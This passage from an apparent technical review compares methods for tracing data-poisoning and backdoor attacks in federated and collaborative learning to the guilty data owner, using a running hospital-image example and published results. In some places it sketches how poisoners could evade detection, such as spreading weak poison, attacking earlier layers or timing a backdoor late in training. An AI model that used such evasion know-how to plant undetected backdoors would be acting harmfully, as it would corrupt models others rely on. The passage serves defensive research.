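The gap was wider for malware, where both attacks poisoned 6,000 files, or 1% of the training data. When the trigger was a random set of file features, UTrace flagged 33% of malicious owners acting alone and 1.6% of those in groups of four. When the attacker chose features that the model relied on heavily, the rates were 100% and 98.4%. Rose and colleagues suggest that important features leave a clearer trace of the backdoor in the gradients. Detection therefore depends on the trigger as well as on the amount of poison. UTrace flagged no innocent owners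 in the text or malware tests.

### Does poison have to resemble the failure it causes?

UTrace assumes that poisoned examples must have gradients more similar to the gradient for q than honest examples do, because honest examples do not push the model strongly enough towards the misclassification. Hammoudeh and Lowd similarly argue that if an attacker can add only a few examples, each one has to be highly influential.

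That argument is weaker when the attacker is a data owner. One of ten equal owners controls a tenth of the training data, so it can use many poisoned examples that each have a small effect. Suppose hospital B replaces its five poisoned photographs with 500 that score only 0.15 each. If all the gradients are equally long, the new photographs push the model about 17 times as hard in total (500 × 0.15 = 75, compared with 5 × 0.9 = 4.5). But if B also has 32 clean photographs that score 0.2, none of the poisoned ones are in the top 32, and B's score falls from 0.31 to 0.20. A larger k would expose this attack but would make small amounts of poison harder to detect. Rose and colleagues did not test such an attack, so it is unclear whether poison this weakly aligned could plant a reliable backdoor.

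An attacker might also influence the target input indirectly. Poisoned photographs could change the earlier layers so that the network represents a lesion with a blue dot like a harmless mole, even though the poisoned photographs have little in common with q. Clean photographs of harmless moles would then be most similar to q, and their honest owners could get the highest scores. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that indirect attacks might be possible but did not build one. Storing only final-layer gradients makes UTrace more vulnerable to them, because those gradients don't directly measure how each example changed the earlier layers.

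Timing can also hide the alignment. Rose and colleagues saved checkpoints at even intervals, which they note may work badly if the model learns the attack very early or very late. The learning rates add to the problem. For CIFAR-10, the rate fell to a tenth after ten of the 30 passes through the data and fell twice more later, so with evenly spaced checkpoints, about 90% of the weight in the score comes from the first third of training. A backdoor learned in the last third would barely affect the score. Pruthi and colleagues got better estimates from checkpoints where the loss was falling quickly than from evenly spaced ones. But nobody can track the loss on q during training, because q is not yet known.

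Some of the experimental support for the premise comes from attacks that satisfy it by design. Witches' Brew alters images so that their gradients match the target input's gradient, which is almost exactly what UTrace measures. Sleeper Agent is based on the same technique but has to work on many inputs that contain the trigger, which may explain why its poison aligns less closely with any one of them.

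Rose and colleagues designed some attacks to evade unlearning-based detection methods, but did not design any to evade UTrace. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that GAS remained effective against an attacker who optimised the poison to evade it, though they tested it on finding individual poisoned examples rather than ranking owners.

The premise also requires that honest examples not align too closely with q, which the near-uniform data split made easy to satisfy. A label-rich honest data owner could also score high here, and UTrace has no second score like the one in FLForensics that might clear it.

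### Making sure the investigation uses the original data

UTrace can run on the stored gradients without the owners. But an investigator who wanted to retrain the model, or to examine layers missing from the record, would need the data again. Hospital B could then leave out its five poisoned photographs, which would lower its score from 0.31 to 0.20.

An auditor whom everyone trusts wouldn't solve this because, as *Holding Secrets Accountable* points out, the parties could deliberately or mistakenly give the auditor different data from what they used in training. To rule that out, the auditor would have to observe the whole process from the start. Keeping the secure computation running from training until the last possible investigation would also work in theory, but it would take too many resources with many parties and require protecting a large amount of secret data for years.

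The paper's own system, Arc, uses cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short value computed from a dataset. It doesn't reveal the data, but it makes it practically impossible to substitute a different dataset later. Training produces a receipt that ties the owners' data to the finished model. When a user asks for a prediction, Arc adds the input and the prediction to the receipt, which the user keeps.

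If the user requests an investigation, the servers check that the data, the model and the prediction match the receipt. The protocol also identifies any party that disrupts the investigation, so Hospital B must either hand over the poisoned photographs or be identified as the party that blocked it. The check against the receipt is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives tested in the paper, and its commitments are up to a million times smaller.

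A commitment shows only that the data haven't changed since training, not that they were clean then. The receipt prevents a user from inventing a failure, because it shows that the model gave that answer to that input, but it can't stop a user from searching for a genuine error that makes an honest owner look guilty. Rose and colleagues suggest adding commitments to UTrace but did not include them in the system they measured, so their running times do not cover these checks.

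## Retraining without one party at a time

A leave-one-party-out test retrains the model from scratch without one party. That party is responsible for a wrong label on an input if the model trained with all parties gives the input that label and the retrained model does not.

The investigator can also measure how much the loss changes:

d(k) = L(x, y; T(P without k)) − L(x, y; T(P))

If retraining without party k lowers the wrong label's probability from 90% to 60%, the model still makes the error, but d(k) is 0.41. A positive value means the wrong label became less likely.

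Retraining without a party directly tests whether the failure depended on that party. It doesn't rely on the assumptions about gradients behind FLForensics and UTrace, so it could expose indirect attacks that might escape UTrace. It also needs no training record, and it clears a party with unusual data if the error persists without that party. An accused hospital can understand the result without knowing about gradients. If the test identifies the culprit, the investigator already has a model trained without that party.

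### How many retrainings the test takes

With ten parties, removing each one in turn takes ten retrainings. But several parties may have planted the same poison, so the investigator may also have to remove groups. If most parties are honest, at most four are malicious. That adds 45 groups of two, 120 of three and 210 of four, for a total of 385 retrainings. With 100 clients, there are 4,950 pairs alone.

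Retraining once per group isn't enough, because two runs on the same data produce different models. The starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random. Reusing the same random numbers doesn't solve the problem, because removing a party still changes the batches, and small differences grow as training continues.

Suppose one of ten hospitals planted a backdoor that causes a particular error in 80% of training runs. An investigator retrains the model once without each hospital in turn and blames a hospital if the error is absent. Each of the nine honest hospitals has a 20% chance of being blamed, because the backdoor doesn't cause the error in every run. The chance that at least one honest hospital is blamed is 87%. If the investigator retrains five times without each hospital and blames it only when the error is absent every time, that chance falls to 0.3%. The guilty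 hospital is still blamed, provided that the error never occurs without the backdoor.

Running each retraining five times brings the total to 50 for single removals and 1,925 for all groups of up to four. The investigator should also retrain several times with every party included, to find out how often the error occurs anyway. Rose and colleagues give the highly variable success of two attacks, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent, as one reason both are hard to trace.

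### Poison Forensics: unlearning clusters of examples

Approximate unlearning is a cheaper substitute. Instead of training a new model, the investigator adjusts the existing one to imitate a model that never saw certain data. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, used this to search for poisoned examples in a pooled dataset. They chose it over retraining to save computation and to avoid the random variation between runs. The method works as follows:

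1. For each training example, the investigator computes the gradient that would move the model towards giving every label the same probability. This approximates the effect of forgetting the example.
2. A clustering method divides the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. The investigator unlearns one cluster by training the model to give equal probabilities on that cluster's examples while keeping its answers on the rest of the data.
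4. If the wrong label on the misclassified input is at least as likely as before, the investigator discards the cluster as innocent.
5. The investigator divides the remaining examples again and repeats the process until there is nothing left to discard. The remaining examples are the suspected poison.

The fourth step works because discarding clean data raises the share of poison in what remains, which shouldn't weaken the attack. Working with clusters rather than single examples also helps, because an attack usually needs a critical mass of poison, and removing one poisoned photograph out of hundreds would change almost nothing.

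Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. At least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. An investigation took about 11 minutes for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and three and a half hours for a dataset of 2.6 million faces. An older Hessian-based technique found less than 69% of the poisoned examples in the same CIFAR-10 attack and had not finished after 15 days on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

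An investigator can trace the remaining examples to parties by checking who supplied them. This should work well when parties share the same poison. Hospitals C and D hold identical photographs with green dots, so these should fall into the same cluster, and unlearning that cluster removes both copies at once. However, the investigator needs access to everyone's training data, and the method was less accurate at identifying clients than at identifying examples. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, it flagged ten honest clients as malicious.

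Secure multi-party computation would keep the data hidden during the search, but it would require a lot of computation. Rose and colleagues point out that every round of clustering would have to process the whole dataset, including the discarded examples, because skipping them would reveal which ones they were.

### Camel: unlearning each owner

*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022) proposed audits that trace a failure to the responsible party when the data are encrypted. Its method, Camel, unlearns one owner's entire dataset at a time and checks whether this corrects the error. With ten owners, this produces ten adjusted models, each approximating the model the other nine owners would have trained.

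The servers can prepare these models before anyone reports a failure, because unlearning an owner doesn't depend on the misclassified input. An investigation then consists of ten predictions. Under a security model that allows for cheating servers, this took 27 seconds for CIFAR-10 on a local network and 73 minutes on a slow one.

Preparing the models took 696 hours even under the weaker security model, a time Rose and colleagues compare to that of a full training run. Actually retraining without each of the ten owners in turn would take about nine times as long, or nearly nine months, since each run uses nine tenths of the data. Retraining without each possible group of up to four owners would take about 20 years, although servers could do many of the runs at the same time.

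### Why removing one of two identical poisoners may change nothing

Even an investigator with unlimited computing power can miss the culprits. Rose and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the share of poison in the training data doesn't affect which models are optimal, as long as the data includes both poison and clean examples.

Let C(w) be the average loss of model w on the clean data and Q(w) its average loss on the poisoned data. If a share s of the training data is poisoned, training tries to minimise:

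(1 − s) · C(w) + s · Q(w)

Let c be the lowest loss that any model can reach on the clean data, and q the lowest that any model can reach on the poisoned data. The theorem assumes that a single model can reach both. The proof has four steps:

1. No model has a clean loss below c or a poisoned loss below q, so the combined loss is never below (1 − s)c + sq.
2. The model that reaches both c and q has exactly this combined loss, so it is optimal.
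3. A model with a higher loss on either kind of data has a higher combined loss, because it can't make up the difference by going below the minimum on the other kind. It is therefore not optimal.
4. The optimal models are therefore exactly those that fit both kinds of data as well as possible. This is true for every s between 0 and 1.

Suppose ten owners hold equally large datasets. Eight have the same clean dataset and two have the same poisoned one, so the poisoners' share of the data, s, is 20%. Removing one poisoner lowers s to about 11%, but the optimal models stay the same, so perfect training can still produce the backdoored model. Only removing both poisoners brings s to zero, so that the model no longer has to fit the poisoned data.

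A backdoor can meet the theorem's main condition because clean photographs don't contain the trigger, such as a dot. A flexible enough network can learn the correct label for every photograph without the dot and the wrong label for every photograph with it. But simple label flipping can violate the condition. If two hospitals label a photograph "harmless" and eight label the same photograph "suspicious", no model can agree with all of them. The best model gives "harmless" a probability of 20%, which falls to 11% when one of the two hospitals leaves.

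### When the amount of poison matters

Real training doesn't reach an optimum. With cross-entropy loss, one may not exist, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident but never reaches zero. The trained model therefore depends on how long training lasts and how quickly it learns each kind of data.

Suppose a model learns a backdoor at a speed proportional to the share of poisoned data, and needs 25 passes through the data when that share is 20%. Removing one of the two poisoners lowers the share to 11%, so the model would need 45 passes. If training lasts 30 passes, removing either poisoner prevents the backdoor, and the test correctly identifies both. If training lasts 50 passes, the model learns the backdoor even with one poisoner removed, so the test misses both.

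The theorem also covers only how well the model fits its training data. The misclassified input is usually a new photograph, and two models that fit the poisoned photographs equally well may classify it differently. With fewer poisoned examples, the model might memorise those photographs instead of learning that any dot means "harmless".

Experiments confirm that the poison share matters. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoors planted by several federated clients together, compared a single attacker with several who used the same trigger. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. Removing one of several weak attackers may therefore correct the error.

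But the same experiments show that poison can be redundant without being identical. In some of them, each attacker trained on a different piece of the trigger, yet the finished models responded to their most effective single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the full trigger. An investigator who retrained without one of these attackers might well find that the others' pieces still caused the error.

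### Why approximate unlearning copes better with shared poison

Camel approximates retraining without an owner by unlearning, which replaces that owner's labels with equal probabilities for every label instead of removing the data. This difference helps when the owner is malicious, because it trains the model to be uncertain about inputs with the trigger, which works against the other owners' poison.

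Rose and colleagues analyse this for an idealised model that reproduces the labels in its training data exactly. Suppose there are ten classes, the trigger never appears in clean data and n malicious owners hold equal amounts of poison. Unlearning one of them reduces the wrong label's probability from 1 to:

1 − (1/n) · (1 − 1/10)

Unlearning an honest owner leaves the probability at 1. The table compares this with retraining under the conditions of the theorem.

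| Malicious owners | Wrong label's probability after unlearning one | Loss | Does retraining without one remove the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | No |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.36 | No |
| 4 | 0.775 | 0.25 | No |

With two or more malicious owners, the wrong label is still the most likely after unlearning any one of them, so an auditor who only checks whether the error disappears would clear everyone. But the loss is still higher after unlearning a malicious owner than after unlearning an honest one, so ranking owners by loss would put the malicious ones first. Setting a threshold is harder, because each additional malicious owner brings the losses for malicious owners closer to those for honest owners.

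### Tests with one to four malicious owners

The experiments follow this pattern. Rose and colleagues tested loss-based unlearning on CIFAR-10 with the same ten owners, four attacks and method of setting the threshold that they used for UTrace. The table gives the share of malicious owners that the unlearning method accused:

| Attack | One malicious owner | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
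| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 92.1% | 54.8% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 25.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 79.4% | 47.2% | 23.1% | 9.4% |

For the subpopulation attack, the unlearning method went from flagging nearly every malicious owner to flagging almost none. UTrace's rate fell less, from 72% to 24%. The rankings barely changed. Even with four malicious owners, the unlearning method's mean reciprocal rank was 0.99, so one of them almost always ranked first.

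The method caught every malicious owner in the BadNets tests, but it also accused honest ones. With one malicious owner among the ten, it accused 2.5% of honest owners instead of the intended 0.1%, so about 18% of the owners it accused were innocent. Rose and colleagues explain that the model learns this backdoor so well that its loss on the target input is tiny. Unlearning an honest owner can then change the loss by several orders of magnitude without correcting the error.

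Doubling the number of owners to 20 made the subpopulation attack harder to trace. Unlearning identified 40% of the malicious owners when there were two and none when there were eight, while UTrace identified 96% and 60%. But on Fashion-MNIST, unlearning ranked every malicious owner above every honest one for all the attacks, and UTrace did not. Unlearning is still generally the weaker choice when the poisoned data is spread across several owners.

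An attacker who knows about the unlearning score can reduce its accuracy much more. Rose and colleagues designed attacks to do this, and in the worst case, with a single malicious owner, the method's ranking accuracy fell to 0.32. Ranking the ten owners at random would score 0.29 on average. UTrace's accuracy stayed above 0.99 against the same attacks, but they were not designed to evade UTrace.

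### Removing several parties together

If C and D planted the same backdoor, retraining without both removes it, but so does retraining without C, D and any other hospital. Of the 385 groups of up to four hospitals, 37 contain both C and D, and 36 of those also contain other hospitals. The investigator therefore has to look for the smallest group whose removal corrects the error.

A ranking from another method can shorten the search. Suppose UTrace ranks C first, the clinic second and D third. The investigator could proceed as follows:

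1. Retrain without C, then without C and the clinic, then without all three. The error disappears at the third attempt.
2. Put the clinic back and retrain. The error stays away, which clears the clinic.
3. Put C back but leave D out, then put D back but leave C out. The error returns each time, which implicates both.

This takes six retrainings instead of 385, or 30 if each is run five times. It assumes that removing more parties never brings the error back, but removing many honest hospitals could leave too few examples of an unusual lesion and cause the same error for a different reason. With very few parties, testing every combination may be more practical.

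### Training separate models and letting them vote

Retraining takes a lot of computation because every party influences the same set of parameters. If each party trains its own model and the models vote on every prediction, the investigator can leave a party out by ignoring its vote. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) develops this voting approach for secure multi-party computation. Each party trains a model on its own data and splits the model into secret shares. The servers reject models that perform poorly on examples from all the parties, then use the rest to vote.

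A poisoned dataset can corrupt only its owner's model. Suppose eight of the ten hospitals' models label a lesion "suspicious" and two label it "harmless". An attacker would have to change three of the eight "suspicious" votes to produce a tie, so poisoning any two more hospitals can't change the answer. In a test with 20 owners and images of the digits 1 and 7, poisoning one owner's data gave a jointly trained model a backdoor that worked every time. With SafeNet, the backdoor never worked, even when nine of the owners were malicious.

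Voting also lets an investigator test the removal of groups with almost no computation. Once the investigator has the ten votes on an input, checking all 385 groups takes only 385 recounts, with no random variation. However, a recount can't distinguish a poisoned vote from an honest mistake. Suppose a lesion with a green dot is so hard to classify that the models from four honest hospitals wrongly label it "harmless", and so do the models from C and D. The vote is six to four for the wrong answer. Removing any two of the six produces a tie, whether or not the two include C or D.

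With separate models, the investigator can run a better test by submitting the same photograph without the dot and seeing which models change their answer. C's and D's models should switch to "suspicious", while honest owners' models that were simply wrong should still answer "harmless". With a jointly trained model, the same test would show that the dot changes the answer, but not who trained the model to respond to it. SafeNet normally counts the votes in secret, so the owners would have to agree in advance to let an investigator see individual votes.

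### The price in accuracy

Each model learns from only one party's data. Chaudhari and colleagues tested SafeNet on CIFAR-10 by dividing the images among ten owners. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so the owners only had to train its last layer. SafeNet's accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 65% for joint training and 54% for a typical owner's model. The loss of about two percentage points from joint training is modest, but would probably be larger if each owner had to train a whole network from scratch.

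The guarantees are also weaker for difficult tasks. The same ensemble was certain to classify 51.9% of the images correctly whatever one malicious owner did, and 39.8% whatever two did. A separate theorem covers the accuracy of the ensemble as a whole. If m owners take part and honest models make errors at a rate of at most p, it allows for this many malicious owners:

m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

With ten owners, this is four when p is 10% and two when p is 37.5%. It is less than one when p is 46%, the typical error rate of a single owner's CIFAR-10 model. The theorem also assumes that honest models make independent errors, which is unlikely if some photographs are hard for every model to classify.

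Training is much faster because each owner trains its model without encryption. For one network that classified photographs of clothing, SafeNet trained 39 times faster than the usual encrypted method. Predictions took longer, 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers had to run every model. When the owners share most of a pretrained network, as they did for CIFAR-10, the extra time is negligible.

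SafeNet becomes less accurate as the owners' data become more different. If only one hospital has examples of a rare disease, the other nine hospitals' models will outvote its model. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that owners check the ensemble's accuracy after training and return to joint training if it is too low, but they would then lose the ability to remove an owner with little computation.

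Training one model per group of clients is a compromise that gives each model more data while still letting a malicious client corrupt only one vote. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studies clients of several types, where each type holds entirely different classes. When a server assigns such clients to groups at random, some groups may lack whole classes, and the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on chance. CARVY-FL estimates each client's type from its first update, then spreads the types across the groups. In tests on images, this method tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping.

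Larger groups mean fewer votes, so it takes fewer malicious hospitals to control the majority. If ten hospitals form five groups of two, three malicious hospitals in different groups are enough, whereas with one model per hospital it would take six. Ignoring a corrupted group's vote also discards the honest hospital's contribution, unless that hospital trains a new model alone or joins another group, whose model then needs retraining. The investigator still has to work out which of the two hospitals was responsible.

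## Honest parties whose data differ from the rest

Honest parties' data can differ in three ways. One hospital may see more harmless lesions than another, so its mix of labels differs. It may use a different camera or treat a different population, so its images look different even when the diagnosis is the same. It may also hold more data. Real groups usually combine all three differences, but most experiments vary only the mix of labels.

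The table shows how well each family of methods can be expected to cope, judging from the experiments and from how the methods work.

| Method | Different label mix | Different inputs | Different amounts of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing clients' updates | Depends on the detector | Only if the server also uses each client's history | Poorly if the length of an update counts |
| FLForensics | Well, except at high skew | Poorly | Probably well, but untested |
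| UTrace | Untested | Poorly | Gives large owners higher scores |
| Retraining without one party | Well, if the backdoor is strong | Poorly | Less well if the party is large |

### Different mixes of labels

Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics to handle clients with different label mixes. It uses a second score, computed from a control input with the same label, to clear honest clients that hold many examples of that label. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 at four values of rho, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. Each client held about 500 images.

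| rho | Images of the client's main class | Images of each other class | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (IID) | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 150 | 39 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 28 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 350 | 17 | 15% | 0% |

The only errors were three malicious clients that the method missed at rho = 0.7. This may be because malicious clients keep their clean images, so one whose main class is the target label also holds many clean images with that label, and more as rho rises. For honest clients, this kind of error is better than a false accusation. But the test stopped at rho = 0.7, and rho can go up to 1, where each client holds a single class.

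With one score instead of two, the method flagged 12.5% of honest clients as malicious at the default rho of 0.5. Jia and colleagues did not report results for this variant at other values of rho. The problem also depends on the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same rho, the one-score variant flagged no honest clients in two of the three attacks.

Uneven classes can also cause Poison Forensics, which searches for poison by unlearning clusters of examples, to flag clean data. In a test on pooled images where the target label was one of the larger classes, it flagged 18.9% of the clean images. FLForensics, treating each image as a client, flagged 0.8%.

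*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* varied how much clients' label mixes differed, using a parameter rho, and found no steady decline in detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious. Against a scaling attack, FLDetector's accuracy was 0.86, 1.00 and 0.92 at rho = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and FLAME's was 0.82, 0.84 and 0.90. A decline would be expected in detectors that compare clients with each other, because natural differences between clients make honest updates vary widely (*GShield*, 2025).

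These figures may be unreliable. One of the paper's proposed detectors is designed to reject about half of the clients in every round. With no attackers, it should therefore classify only about half of the clients correctly, but the paper reports between 92% and 99%.

UTrace has not been tested in a comparable way, because Rose and colleagues gave owners nearly identical mixes of classes (alpha = 100) in all their experiments. At alpha = 1, a class's share of an owner's data would typically differ from 10% by 21 percentage points instead of three, and many owners would have almost no examples of several classes. UTrace's low false positive rates therefore don't show how it would perform when owners' data are dissimilar.

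A rough calculation suggests that label mix would moderately affect the scores. An honest owner's 32 highest-scoring images will mostly have the target label. If the scores of images with that label follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07, the top 32 average about 0.14 above the mean for an owner with 500 such images and about 0.18 above it for an owner with 2,500. Having five times as many examples of the target label would therefore raise an owner's score by about 0.04, compared with the 0.11 that poison added to hospital B's score in the earlier example.

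The threshold for accusing an owner may be a bigger problem. Rose and colleagues set it using clean models whose owners also had nearly identical data. If the owners' data differed more, honest owners' scores would vary more, and more of them would exceed the threshold.

If an honest hospital has many examples of one label, retraining without that hospital makes the model slightly less likely to predict the label. This could correct a borderline error, but it shouldn't remove a strong backdoor that another hospital planted.

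### Different amounts of data

A client with more data usually takes more training steps per round and sends a longer update. Because FLForensics rescales updates, the extra length doesn't raise a large client's score. Rescaling has a drawback for small clients, whose updates are more erratic because they come from fewer examples, but the erratic variation should partly average out over many checkpoints. The simulated splits gave all clients about the same amount of data, so they didn't test either effect.

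FLDetector does not rescale updates, so its prediction errors would probably be larger for a large client. UTrace has a milder form of the same problem, as it tends to give large owners higher scores.

When an investigator retrains without a hospital that holds half of the data, the model may change only because it was trained on half as much data. The investigator could check this by keeping the hospital and removing the same amount of data at random from all the parties. If the error disappears in both cases, the result isn't evidence against that hospital in particular.

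### An attack's strength depends on who holds the relevant class

Differences between parties also affect how much damage a malicious party can do. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) started from a pretrained image model and had ten clients train only its last layer, on sketches of ten kinds of object. Each client held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, and the mix of objects varied widely between clients. The malicious clients relabeled all their circles as donuts. The table gives the results after 50 rounds of plain averaging.

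| Malicious clients | Their share of all training data | Their share of all circles | Circles classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Five malicious clients with half of the training data had no effect, while three clients with a third of the data did have an effect. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that averaging these updates is roughly equivalent to training on the pooled data, so the model classifies a circle as a donut only if most circles are labeled as donuts. They ran each setting once, and the relationship may be looser when clients train the whole network.

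The severity of a failure is therefore a poor guide to the number of malicious clients. In the group of three, two clients together held at least 45% of all the circles, judging from the published counts. A third client that relabeled only a few circles would be just as malicious, but it would get a low influence score, and retraining without it would change little. Methods that measure influence or necessity find the clients whose poisoning affected the model, but they may miss others that took part.

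A federated server normally can't see how many circles each client held, and a malicious client could lie about its number. An investigator who knew the true numbers could work out which clients were able to cause the error. But a large number of circles isn't a sign of guilt, because honest clients with many correctly labeled circles make the error less common. Suppose one honest client held 200 of the 1,381 circles. Retraining without that client would raise the mislabeled share from 64% to 75% and should make the error more common, which would suggest that the client didn't cause it.

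Backdoors followed a different pattern. In a second set of runs, malicious clients added a small pattern to 20% of their sketches and labeled them "donut". The attack success rate rose with the share of all training sketches that carried the pattern:

| Malicious clients | Sketches with the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 31.3% |
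| 10 | 20.0% | 54.7% |

Almost any sketch can carry a trigger, so the amount of data a malicious client held mattered more than its mix of classes.

Comparing updates may reveal malicious clients whose attack failed. Perifanis and Pavlidis also ran FLTrust, which scores each client by how closely the direction of its update matches that of an update the server computes from clean data. The five clients whose relabeling had no effect had an average score of 0.285, while the honest clients averaged 0.429. The paper gives only averages, so it's unclear whether any honest client scored as low as the malicious ones.

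### A scanner that leaves a mark

Differences in the inputs are the hardest to deal with. Suppose that, of the ten hospitals, only hospital E has a skin scanner that adds a small ruler to the corner of every image. Nurses use it for routine check-ups, where nearly all lesions are harmless. Patients with worrying symptoms go to a specialist, who uses an ordinary camera, and most of their lesions are suspicious. Every label is correct, but almost all of E's images with a ruler are labelled "harmless".

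The model learns this rule. After release, the specialist starts using the scanner too, and the model classifies a dangerous lesion as harmless. The investigator finds that removing the ruler from the image corrects the answer, just as removing a backdoor trigger would.

The earlier two-parameter example shows how FLForensics would score E. Raising the first parameter makes "harmless" more likely mainly for images with the ruler, and raising the second does so mainly for those without it. E's update raises the first and lowers the second, because most of its images without a ruler are suspicious. Hospital F is label-rich, each hospital is its own cluster, and nobody has poisoned anything.

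| Hospital | Update | s (misclassified image) | s' (control without ruler) | Ratio s'/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| F | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.21 |

The threshold is (−0.09 + 0.92) / (0.90 + 0.76) = 0.50, so the server clears F and accuses E. The preliminary check for ordinary mistakes doesn't help, because it requires every ratio to be between 0.2 and 5.

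The control input clears F because F's data make "harmless" more likely for all images. It does not clear E, because E's data make that label more likely only for images with a ruler, and the control has the right label but no ruler. The investigator could instead use a control image of a harmless lesion with a ruler. E would then get a high second score, but so would a hospital that had used the ruler as a trigger, because both would have taught the model the same rule.

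The other methods are likely to blame E as well:

- UTrace would give E a high score because E's check-up images share both the ruler and the label with the misclassified image. Rose and colleagues assume that honest examples don't align this closely with the input under investigation.
- Retraining without E would remove the error, since no other hospital has images with the ruler.
- If each hospital trained its own model, E's would be the one that changed its answer when the investigator removed the ruler.

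Agreement between these methods would not be independent evidence of an attack, because they all correctly detect that E's data caused the error. A detector that compares each client with its own past might clear E if E had used the scanner since the start of training.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this problem is unavoidable. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels, and the trained model became more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures. A tennis ball had a similar effect without any change to the training data. They also cite work showing that antlers make models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to predict "deer". An honest client that held most of the deer pictures could come under suspicion for such an error.

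Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. Their method assumes that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect, measured by how quickly the model's output changes as training examples with that feature are added. The ruler could easily meet that description. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger anyway, so a defence has no reason to target the planted one. That argument makes sense for protecting a model, but it doesn't justify accusing a hospital, because the strongest feature may be natural.

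To clear E, an investigator would have to examine its data. If doctors look at E's images that contain rulers and agree that the lesions are harmless, E did not mislabel them. But an attacker could also have added rulers to images of harmless lesions, much as Khaddaj and colleagues did with the hats. The investigator would then need evidence from outside the dataset, such as the scanner's purchase records or its original image files.

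Some systems deliberately treat honest clients with unusual data the same way as attackers. In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2025) simulated blood cells, grease spots and similar flaws in the tissue images of three out of ten clients. Their detector is meant to exclude such clients along with malicious ones, because both make the model worse, so an exclusion doesn't show that a client attacked. The detector ranks clients by how much their models differ in direction from the others', then excludes everyone above the largest gap in the ranking. Some gap is always the largest, so it would exclude at least one client even if all ten were sound.

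### Tests on naturally divided data

A split based on rho or alpha cannot reproduce the scanner problem. A better test would use data that different people or institutions collected themselves.

The tweets in the FLForensics experiments come close to data that differ naturally between clients, since they came from 927 real Twitter users. But Jia and colleagues grouped these users at random into 100 clients, about nine users each, which would have averaged out many of the individual differences. The table shows the total number of honest clients accused across all the attacks.

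| Data | Tests | Accused with one score | Accused with two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, simulated split | 12 | 78 | 1 |
| Tweets, grouped by user | 3 | 28 | 5 |

The second score removed nearly all the false accusations for images but left five for tweets, perhaps for reasons other than how the data were divided. The control input was a string of random words, and when Jia and colleagues used a real tweet instead, the false accusations fell to two. The tweets also had only two possible labels, compared with ten for each image dataset.

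*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* uses FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that is naturally divided by writer. The closest comparison is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the researchers divided with rho = 0.5. The table shows the share of clients that each of three detectors flagged when there were no attackers.

| Detector | MNIST, simulated split | FEMNIST, divided by writer |
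|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | 48% | 37% |
| FLAME | 43% | 39% |
| FLTrust | 23% | 11% |

Of the nine detectors the paper tested, five flagged fewer honest clients with the natural division, three flagged more, and one flagged none in either case. The results were also mixed under a scaling attack. The paper's false positive and false negative rates match its accuracy figures only if the two rates are swapped. With the rates swapped, FLAME flagged 16% of honest clients on MNIST and 29% on FEMNIST, while FLTrust flagged 9% on MNIST and none on FEMNIST.

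Natural divisions may not always be harder than simulated ones. At rho = 0.5, half of a client's digits are the same number, which may set clients apart more than differences in handwriting do. FLTracer's good results on smartphone users' movement data also suggest this.

But writers and phone users probably differ from each other less than hospitals with different equipment do. There are no published results for FLForensics or UTrace on data divided by hospital. Konstantin and colleagues used medical images but divided them into equal portions, and they describe the dataset as homogeneous. Researchers could run a useful test without an attacker by training a clean model on images from hospitals with different scanners, investigating its ordinary mistakes, and counting how often each method identified a hospital as malicious.

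## Groups of only a few parties

Hospitals and companies that train models together usually form much smaller groups than those in most federated experiments. In MELLODDY, a European drug-discovery project, ten pharmaceutical companies trained a model to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács et al., 2022) reports that the main data covered more than 40,000 types of test and about 20 million compounds. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, all ten took part in a full joint run.

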